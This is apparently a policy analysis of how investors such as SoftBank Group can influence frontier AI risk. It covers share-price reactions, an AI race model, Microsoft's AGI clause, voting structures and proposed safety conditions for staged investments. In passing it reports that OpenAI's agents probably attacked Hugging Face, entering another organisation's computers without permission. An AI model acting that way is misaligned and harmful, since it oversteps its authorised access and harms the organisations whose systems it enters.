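### Did SoftBank say more in November?

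The published accounts of the November 10 results describe no comment from SoftBank on the safety of OpenAI's models. Goto may have made one that reporters left out because they had a $7 billion loss to explain. Lee reports that Goto discussed data-centre equipment, the loan-to-value ratio and the US midterm elections, among other subjects, and said the company had to "watch closely" how the elections affected attitudes to AI. In the quotations that newspapers published, Goto said the OpenAI investment was "progressing well" and expressed no reservations about the pauses.

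Kageyama (2026), in *Japanese investor SoftBank Group sinks into losses as company's AI hopes falter*, likewise attributed the company's troubles to worries about AI investments. She also described a security scandal, but it concerned Nvidia's chief executive and possible Chinese access to Nvidia chips.

By early December, the news about OpenAI was mainly commercial. The company had released another model, GPT-6.2, which sold badly at first, and it was still expanding with SoftBank. *SoftBank Aktie*, the December 3 report, cites Reuters as saying that OpenAI was negotiating with SB Energy to install about 300 megawatts of its own AI chips in a data centre, for which SB Energy might borrow billions of dollars. None of these December reports mentions safety terms in the talks.

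### Did investors punish caution on September 14?

SoftBank's shares fell sharply on September 14, the first trading day after Altman backed slower development. Euronews linked the two events in its headline, *SoftBank shares plunge as calls grow to slow AI development* (2026). If the two are connected, SoftBank's investors have a financial reason to want AI labs to be less careful about safety.

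The shares closed at ¥5,839, down 10.7% from ¥6,540. Mint reported a fall of more than 14%, but the lowest price it gave for the day, ¥5,678, was down about 13%. SoftBank Group has roughly 5.7 billion shares, so the fall at the close reduced its market value by about ¥4 trillion, or $26 billion.

Other companies that depend on AI fell less. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, fell about 1%, and SK hynix, a South Korean maker of memory chips, fell about 6%. A simple way to estimate the effect of news on a share is to compare it with similar shares:

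1. Start with the actual change, which was a fall of 10.7%.
2. Estimate how far the share would have fallen without the news, using companies that face the same general conditions.
3. Subtract the second figure from the first.
4. Check whether the difference is large compared with the share's usual movements.

The result depends heavily on which company SoftBank is compared with. Its shares fell 9.7 percentage points more than TSMC's but only 4.7 points more than SK hynix's. SoftBank's shares may also normally move more than either company's because it borrows to invest. If SoftBank usually fell 1.5% when SK hynix fell 1%, for instance, a 9% fall would have been normal that day, leaving only 1.7 points to explain.

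Slower AI development would reduce demand for chips, so the safety news probably lowered SK hynix's shares too. Subtracting SK hynix's fall from SoftBank's would then remove part of the effect the comparison is supposed to measure. An ideal comparison company would resemble SoftBank in every way except its exposure to AI, but no such company exists.

SoftBank had other bad news. Altman had ruled out a 2026 listing for OpenAI, which SoftBank wanted in order to raise cash. Bloomberg reported the new $11.87 billion loan on the same day. Mint also mentions a planned sale of ¥1 trillion in bonds to Japanese savers, growing competition among AI companies and the security breaches themselves. The share price reflects investors' reactions to all of these, so a single day's fall does not show how much each one contributed.

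The delayed listing makes financial and safety concerns especially hard to separate, because Altman connected the delay with OpenAI's safety work. In one sense, the delay was a result of caution. But an investor worried about SoftBank's debts could have sold its shares because of the delay while still believing that safer models would eventually make OpenAI more valuable.

A rough calculation also suggests that the slowdown does not fully explain the $26 billion loss. The loss was about a quarter of the $99.6 billion at which SoftBank valued its OpenAI shares, so investors would have had to decide over one weekend that OpenAI was worth a quarter less. Yet OpenAI was still seeking $1.4 trillion from new investors at the end of the month.

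### How unusual was the fall?

SoftBank's shares moved by similar amounts on several other days that autumn, for reasons that had nothing to do with safety.

| Date in 2026 | SoftBank Group's shares | Main news |
|---|---|---|
| September 14 | Closed down 10.7% | Calls for slower AI development, the delayed OpenAI listing and SoftBank's new loan |
| November 10 | Closed up 13.9% | A recovery in Asian technology shares |
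| November 20 | Down as much as 16.6% | A broad fall in technology shares |
| December 3 | Up 9.2% | Demand for AI shares and OpenAI's talks with SB Energy |
| December 4 | Up as much as 15%, then down as much as 10.3% | A report that OpenAI was missing its revenue target |

SoftBank's shares fell further at their worst on November 20 than at any point on September 14, and EconoTimes' *SoftBank Shares Tumble as AI Sell-Off* (2026) mentions no safety news in its account of the November fall. On December 4 the shares had their sharpest one-day reversal since March 2000, according to Reuters figures in *SoftBank Aktie*, though by one account they ended only 3.5% lower. They also fell steeply on July 17, three days before OpenAI knew that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. A drop of 10.7% was clearly bad, but not so rare that it must have had an exceptional cause.

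These days are a biased sample, because newspapers write about SoftBank's shares when they move a lot. But they do show that investors react strongly to anything that changes when OpenAI will make money or how likely it is to do so.

### Caution or uncertainty?

Some evidence supports the argument that markets punish caution. Technology shares fell after the heads of two leading labs asked for slower development. SoftBank, which is unusually exposed to one of those labs, fell further than TSMC or SK hynix. Yugo Tsuboi, chief strategist at Daiwa Securities, said investors were watching whether AI development would slow.

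However, Tsuboi mainly argued that OpenAI might be worth less than people had expected. Altman had not told investors how much development would slow or for how long, and he had removed the date by which many of them expected a listing. Investors could have sold because they no longer knew when OpenAI's profits would arrive, even if they approved of the reasons for the slowdown.

Anthropic's stock-market listing is the best evidence for this second reading. Amodei had started the September debate with his essay, so investors who disliked caution in itself should have avoided his company. But Anthropic raised a record amount in mid-November. Its shares rose 17% on their first day and were trading at almost $121 by December 3, up from an issue price of $83, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI-Aktie* (2026). Anthropic was also growing quickly, so investors may have bought its shares despite Amodei's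 views, but his public call for restraint evidently did not deter them.

Lenders also continued to fund SoftBank. About a week after the September fall, it completed what Constantin describes as the largest high-yield corporate bond sale on record. Bond buyers care mainly about repayment, and they were willing to lend while OpenAI was slowing down, at least at a high interest rate.

Uncertainty therefore explains the evidence better than a dislike of caution, though the two are hard to separate in practice. OpenAI said in September that it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and gave no date. This rule is sensible for safety because a fixed date could tempt a company to restart before it was ready. But the uncertainty costs money for a shareholder like SoftBank, which has large loans to repay in 2028. OpenAI could reduce that cost without promising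 a date by publishing the tests that its safeguards must pass before training resumes.

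## How can investors without a frontier lab change frontier risk?

An investor that trains no frontier models can affect frontier risk by funding labs, attaching conditions to the money, voting its shares, demanding information, and selling its stake or refusing to invest. Attaching conditions is probably the most useful for safety, but it works only while the lab can't easily get the money elsewhere. Shareholder votes on AI have achieved little so far, partly because founders hold most of the votes at some of the relevant companies.

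### Supplying capital

Labs spend investors' money mostly on computing power and researchers, so more money usually means more capable models sooner. An investor's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without its investment, taking into account what other investors would have done in its place.

Let r be the share of SoftBank Group's $30 billion investment in OpenAI in 2026 that other investors would have replaced if SoftBank had not invested. SoftBank then really added (1 − r) × $30 billion. Nobody knows the true value of r, so the values below are only illustrations.

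| Share replaced (r) | Others would have supplied | SoftBank added |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $15 billion | $15 billion |
| 0.9 | $27 billion | $3 billion |

Even $3 billion is about 65 times the $46 million that Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, gave to AI safety in 2023, according to *AI Governance through Markets* (2025).

The share r was probably lower in March 2025, when few investors could afford to fund OpenAI's plans, than in February 2026. It may have fallen since, because OpenAI raised much less in a later round than it first sought. Other investors won't always fill a funding gap, at least at the price the lab wants.

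This calculation covers only OpenAI's funding. If the investors SoftBank displaced put their $27 billion into rival labs, OpenAI gained $3 billion but frontier development as a whole gained $30 billion. If they bought government bonds instead, frontier development as a whole gained only $3 billion.

Investors can also fund safety. One per cent of SoftBank's $30 billion would be $300 million, more than six times Open Philanthropy's 2023 figure. *AI Governance through Markets* similarly estimates that fund managers could direct about $330 billion towards responsible AI by committing 1% of the assets they control, though it concedes that such investments are not really comparable to charitable grants. But when an investor buys ordinary shares in a lab, the lab decides how to spend the money. An investor who wants some of it to go to safety has to write that into the agreement.

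### What extra money does to a race

More money for one lab also affects how its rivals behave. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

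A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care which team wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on its lead, which the model calls Δ. The reasoning goes like this:

1. The leader chooses safety s. To beat it, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ.
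2. If the second team does this and wins, its AI succeeds with probability s − Δ, so that is what winning is worth to it.
3. If it lets the leader win, the result is worth s(1 − e) to it.
4. The second team therefore has no reason to overtake as long as s − Δ is no more than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The highest safety level the leader can sustain is Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. If it took more care than that, the second team would gain by taking a bigger risk and overtaking it.

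*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model and counts money as part of a team's capability, along with talent and other resources, so an investment changes the lead. The illustration below uses invented numbers, with enmity of 0.8 and an initial lead of 0.4.

| What an investor does | Lead | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4 | 0.50 | 50% |
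| Adds 0.2 to the leader's capability | 0.6 | 0.75 | 25% |
| Adds 0.2 to the second team's capability | 0.2 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Adds 0.4 to the second team's capability | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Adds 1.0 to the second team's capability | 0.6, for the other team | 0.75 | 25% |

In this model, funding the leader makes the race safer because the leader can take more precautions. Funding the second team makes the race more dangerous until that team is well ahead, and funding that brings in extra teams also raises the risk. With enmity at 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five.

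Which row describes SoftBank's investment is hard to say, because the lead shifts between OpenAI and Anthropic. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, but by December OpenAI was missing its revenue target. Neither lab has the secure lead that makes a leader careful in the model, where the worst case is an investment that keeps two labs level.

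Funding a leader may also help less than the model suggests, because rivals may respond by raising more money themselves. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race too, and that racing is not in a racer's own interest once this effect and the added risks are counted. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants competing in a simplified race chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and they also responded to what their opponent had just done. A laboratory game is weak evidence about how OpenAI's board would behave, but it suggests that rivals could respond to a large lead by taking more risks, whereas in the model they give up if the lead is large enough.

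### Setting conditions

Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019, but its rights to OpenAI's technology were to end once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows this condition from 2019, when OpenAI said it would license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies". The clause limited the investor more than the lab, since it denied Microsoft access to the most powerful systems.

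Its main weakness was the definition of AGI. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people, which is too vague to settle a dispute worth billions of dollars. According to documents that The Information reported in 2024, the two companies had instead agreed that OpenAI would have achieved AGI when its systems could earn its earliest investors the maximum profits they were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. This was easier to measure but had little to do with danger, since a model could help somebody build a biological weapon long before it earned that much, and a model that did earn it could be quite safe.

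OpenAI also decided by itself whether it had reached AGI. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft worried OpenAI might declare it too early, and that people saw this power as leverage over Microsoft. The two companies revised the clause in October 2025, when OpenAI completed its restructuring. Under the terms Microsoft (2025) announced:

- An independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI.
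- Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails".
- Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI.
- OpenAI would go on sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before the declaration, its models would have to respect limits on computing power, though these were far above the size of the systems then used to train leading models.

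Six months later the companies changed the agreement again. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", according to Microsoft (2026). Willison takes this to mean the AGI clause is dead. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reports that OpenAI could now sell its models through Microsoft's rivals, and that Microsoft no longer had to share revenue from the OpenAI products it resold.

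The clause shows that a lab and an investor can tie large sums to a technical milestone and appoint outside experts to judge whether it has been met. It also shows how easily such a condition can disappear, because the companies that agreed to it can later agree to drop it. The commitments that California's attorney general obtained from OpenAI are more durable because OpenAI can't release itself from them.

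### Votes and board seats

OpenAI's investors had no vote when its nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but one of them, Microsoft, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. The board had accused him of a lack of candour and had not pointed to a dangerous model, so the dispute was not clearly between profit and safety. But Microsoft, which had computing power and jobs to offer, helped to defeat the only body at OpenAI whose duty was to put the mission first. A future board that wanted to dismiss a chief executive over safety would have to expect the same opposition.

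Anthropic has protected itself from investors more thoroughly. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* describes its classes of shares:

- Strategic partners mostly hold Class N shares, which have no votes except where the law requires them.
- Public investors hold Class A shares, with one vote each.
- The seven founders control one Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters.
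- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial interest in the company, holds Class T stock and uses it to appoint a majority of the board.

An investor could therefore buy every Class A share and still lose most votes. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that this structure may lead to decisions that hurt the share price, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The structure lets the company resist investors who want it to hurry, but also those who want it to be more careful. thezvi concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which looks more like a good governance body than a safety body, and that Anthropic will not slow down unless its rivals do too.

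Shareholders of listed companies can propose resolutions on AI, usually to request a report. The table gives results from Microsoft's December 2025 meeting (Microsoft, 2025) and Alphabet's June 2026 meeting. Alphabet's founders hold shares with ten votes each, so *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) also estimates the result without those shares, assuming they were all voted in line with the board.

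| Proposal | Votes in favour | Estimate without ten-vote shares |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: report on oversight of AI data use | 13.36% | – |
| Microsoft: report on AI tools for oil and gas | 8.75% | – |
| Microsoft: report on censorship in generative AI | 0.69% | – |
| Alphabet: report on oversight of data used to train AI | 12.21% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet: report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.26% | 28.6% |
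| Alphabet: make the audit committee responsible for AI | 3.73% | 11.5% |
| Alphabet: report on water use and AI | 1.50% | 4.6% |

None of these proposals would have passed even without the founders' shares. Shareholder proposals at large American companies averaged 24% support in the first half of 2026, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2026 Proxy Season Review* (2026). Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) shows average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta falling from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. An earlier proposal at Microsoft on the sources of AI data won 36.19%, according to PRI's *MICROSOFT CORPORATION*.

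None of these seven proposals covered dangerous capabilities or loss of control either. The closest was another Microsoft proposal, about how well the company prevents customers from using its AI and cloud services to violate human rights, which won 26.34% of the vote. Investors may be more willing to support a proposal that names a specific harm. This one also had 58 co-filers and the backing of Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises investors on how to vote, according to GeekWire.

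A shareholder proposal that fails can still have some effect. Alphabet set up a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025, then cited it as a reason to reject the proposal about its audit committee. Shareholders may not have caused Alphabet to create the committee, but the company could at least show that it had acted. Meta, by contrast, resisted shareholders' questions about children's safety for years, and in August 2026 agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety, according to The Straits Times.

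Shareholders are also finding it harder to get a proposal onto the ballot. American companies used to ask Securities and Exchange Commission staff whether they could leave a proposal out. The staff largely stopped answering for the 2026 season, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026), and shareholders submitted about 789 proposals, down from 951. Amazon tried to exclude seven proposals, and none reached a vote.

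### Selling or refusing

An investor who sells existing shares takes no money from the company. When SoftBank Group sold its Nvidia stake in 2025, for example, other investors bought the shares and Nvidia's cash did not change.

Selling can still affect a company through its share price. If enough investors sell, the price falls and the company must sell a larger stake to raise the same amount. This takes many like-minded sellers, and anyone who thinks they are wrong can profit by buying.

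An investor that sells its stake also gives up its votes. If SoftBank sold its OpenAI stake in protest, the buyer might use those votes to help remove a cautious director.

Refusing to buy new shares is stronger than selling existing ones because it withholds money from the lab itself, though the lab loses only what other investors don't replace. A supplier can stop one use of its product without ending the whole relationship, which a shareholder can't do by selling. Microsoft did this in September 2025, when it cut off an Israeli military intelligence unit's access to some of its cloud services after finding evidence that supported a Guardian report on surveillance of Palestinian civilians.

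### Demanding information

Norges Bank Investment Management runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which owned shares in 9,200 companies in 2023, and has published what it expects of those companies on AI. Tangen and Ihenacho, the fund's chief executive and chief governance officer, hold boards responsible for AI and want independent experts to verify AI systems and risk management. They also want extra controls on systems that could pose "particularly severe risks" to people or society. That wording is broad enough to cover frontier risk, but it doesn't include a threshold or test.

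The fund has been reluctant to use its votes to get this information. Norges Bank Investment Management voted against a proposal for a report on the sources of AI data and one on AI tools for oil and gas. In both cases it thought the company had no significant gaps in how it managed or reported the risk. Some of this caution is sensible, since a badly written proposal can waste a company's time. The fund also wants companies to adopt AI quickly. Tangen said in Reuters' *Norway wealth fund to firms* (2023) that any company which ignored AI would "disqualify themselves as being complete morons".

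In November 2023, 35 venture investors signed voluntary commitments that Responsible Innovation Labs, a non-profit coalition, had drawn up with advice from the US Commerce Department. Bloomberg's *Top VC firms pledge responsible strategy on AI startups* (2023) lists promises to forecast the risks and benefits of AI and to "audit and test to ensure product safety". The signatories included SoftBank Investment Advisers, a SoftBank Group company that manages investment funds.

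In Axios' *VC firms working with D.C. to "self-regulate" AI startup investing* (2023), a Commerce Department official said these commitments could be "a bridge to regulation". But there seems to be no public account of which signatories kept their promises. Carlson later cited General Catalyst's signature in a statement to the US Senate as evidence of the firm's leading role in policy. A month after the launch, Amnesty International's *Venture capital firms funding generative artificial intelligence ignoring duty* (2023) found that only three of 12 leading investors and start-up programmes mentioned a public commitment to responsible technology when they invested. *AI Governance through Markets* warns of "safety washing", in which companies use safety claims to look good without changing much, and promises that nobody checks encourage this.

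Later efforts have given investors better tools. Project Liberty Institute (2025) and a United Nations human rights project published a paper on the leverage of investors who finance AI. According to Project Liberty Institute's *Advancing Responsible AI Investment Across Asia*, a set of questions for investors to ask before they buy followed. SoftBank Group has also accepted the general idea of investor leverage by joining the Partnership on AI. In welcoming SoftBank, the non-profit said that investment firms "have leverage" in spreading good practice among the companies they own.

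Demanding information from a lab can also increase risk. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, two teams with maximum enmity have a 50% chance of disaster when neither knows its own or the other's capability, and a 67% chance when both know both. A team that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to skimp on safety. An investor should therefore ask about safeguards, incidents and test methods, but keep the lab's rate of progress confidential.

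### Who could make SoftBank Group ask?

Masayoshi Son could change frontier risk most easily. He and two companies named after him held 32.3% of SoftBank Group's shares in March 2025, and the board left the final terms of the OpenAI investments to him or his finance chief. If he wanted a safety condition, he could simply ask for one during negotiations.

Forcing Son to do it would be much harder. Under Japanese company law, shareholders can give the board binding instructions about its investments only by amending the company's articles, which takes two-thirds of the votes cast. Son's side has more than a third of the votes cast whenever turnout is below about 97%, so it can almost always block an amendment. Other shareholders could instead replace the directors by simple majority, but if everybody voted, they would need nearly three-quarters of the votes that Son's side doesn't control.

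Outside directors are better placed. They could insist that the whole board approve the final terms of any large investment in a frontier lab, and ask for a report on the lab's safety before they vote. They already have good reason to look closely at OpenAI, because Son has a personal stake in Vision Fund 2. But Son is the founder, chairman and largest shareholder, so a director who often opposes him may not stay long.

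Lenders have shown that they can change SoftBank's terms. In 2026 they refused to lend against OpenAI's value alone, so SoftBank had to add its own guarantee. They could also have asked for prompt notice of serious incidents at OpenAI, since these might reduce the collateral's value. But the guarantee protects them if OpenAI fails, and lenders who expect their money back in 2028 have little reason to care about a danger that might appear in 2035.

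Ordinary shareholders have mixed incentives. They gain when OpenAI makes fewer everyday mistakes. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), which models the economics of an AI developer and the firms that pay to use its system, finds that the developer can profit from safety spending even when accidents don't damage its reputation. The paper deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks. The incentives are worse for those risks because a shareholder can lose no more than the value of its shares, however many people a model harms.

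Even that loss is uncertain. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little evidence that the big developers would be too poor to pay for the harm they cause. But it suggests that courts are unlikely to hold them liable for many harms that arise when AI agents interact, because it is hard to show who caused them. Anthropic has warned investors that the damages from a catastrophe could be too large for it to insure. Investors who think only about their own returns will therefore ask for less safety than the public needs.

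### Do the AI laws put duties on investors?

The main AI laws put duties on companies that develop, supply or use AI, and not on those that only finance it.

| Law | Who has duties | Does it bind SoftBank Group as OpenAI's investor? |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's AI Act | Companies that develop, provide or use AI, with no penalties | No |
| EU AI Act | Mainly providers, users in business, importers and distributors of AI | No |
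| California's frontier law | Developers of frontier models, with the heaviest duties on large ones | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | No |

A 13% shareholder doesn't become a developer under these laws by paying for the computers, but SoftBank's companies can still come under them for other reasons. SB OAI Japan, for example, falls under the Japanese act because it provides AI in Japan.

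Regulating the developer first makes sense because the developer can test and change the model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* supports this, finding that a minimum safety level raises safety spending whether regulators impose it on the developer or on its customers. It also cites earlier work in which well-meant rules led companies to spend less on safety, so the effect of a rule depends on how it is designed.

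Governments could require anyone who puts more than, say, $1 billion into a frontier lab to disclose whether the agreement contains a safety condition. This would cost very little, and it would let SoftBank's shareholders and the public see what SoftBank had asked for. Japan could impose this rule on SoftBank Group without needing any power over OpenAI. However, investors might write weak conditions just to have something to disclose.

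### Three conditions for a staged payment

SoftBank Group paid OpenAI in three parts in 2026, which would have suited safety conditions well, because each payment gave it a fresh chance to check. These are three conditions that an investor could write into a future agreement with payments of $10 billion:

1. The lab receives each payment only after an outside evaluator has tested its most capable model, including any model that only its own staff use, and has published a summary. Both sides choose a list of acceptable evaluators when they sign.
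2. The lab tells the investor within five days if it learns that one of its models has entered somebody else's computers without permission. If it fails to do so, the next payment moves back by three months.
3. If the lab releases a model that it has rated at its highest danger level, it must show written approval from its safety committee. Until it does, half of the next payment stays in a locked account that neither side can use.

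A court could enforce the outside test quite easily, because it would only have to check whether the evaluator had published a summary. But a lab could get a terrible result and still receive the money. If the investor required a good result, the two sides would have to agree on what counts as good, and the lab would look for the most lenient evaluator on the list. Requiring only a published summary is a reasonable compromise, since customers, regulators and other investors can react to a bad result.

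Requiring a test could also cause trouble with the American government, which can review a foreign investment that gives the investor access to sensitive technical information. A Japanese investor like SoftBank could reduce this problem by leaving the full results with the evaluator and reading only the summary.

With the incident notice condition, SoftBank would have known about the attack on Hugging Face by July 25, 2026, a month before OpenAI published its full report and more than two months before the October payment. The condition penalises the lab only for hiding an incident, because a lab that lost money after every break-in would have a reason not to look for them. It is harder to enforce than the first condition, since the investor may never learn about an incident that the lab conceals. But employees and victims sometimes reveal concealed incidents, and delaying $10 billion by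 three months is a serious penalty.

SoftBank might not want this information. If it had held confidential news of a serious incident while borrowing in August and September, it might have had to tell lenders and bond buyers or postpone the deals. Any investor that borrows this much has a similar reason to prefer not to know, which is one argument for making the notice public.

The release rule relies on the lab's own danger levels and its own committee, so the investor doesn't need to evaluate models. It would have applied to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released after rating it Critical. The agreement should use the danger levels in force on the day of signing, so that the lab can't avoid the rule by rewriting them. Those levels could still be inadequate. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) criticised developers' early frameworks for not defining how much risk they would accept,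 and warned that risk could then keep rising while safeguards became less adequate. The rule also gives the lab a financial reason to rate a dangerous model one level too low, so it works best with the outside test.

The locked account removes one conflict of interest, because the investor can't keep the money if the lab breaks the rule. But an investor that wants to pay would still be tempted to waive every condition. SoftBank wanted to pay in October 2026 because it was buying shares at a price well below OpenAI's later valuation. The agreement could require a third party, such as the OpenAI Foundation or a state attorney general, to approve any waiver.

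All three conditions could also slow the lab that accepts them while its rivals carry on. In the race model, this raises the risk if it shrinks a careful leader's lead. The first two should delay a lab very little, but the third could cause a delay long enough to matter. Investors with stakes in several labs could reduce this problem by asking each for the same terms. Amazon, for example, has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. SoftBank's frontier-model investments are all in OpenAI, so it would have to persuade other investors to join it.
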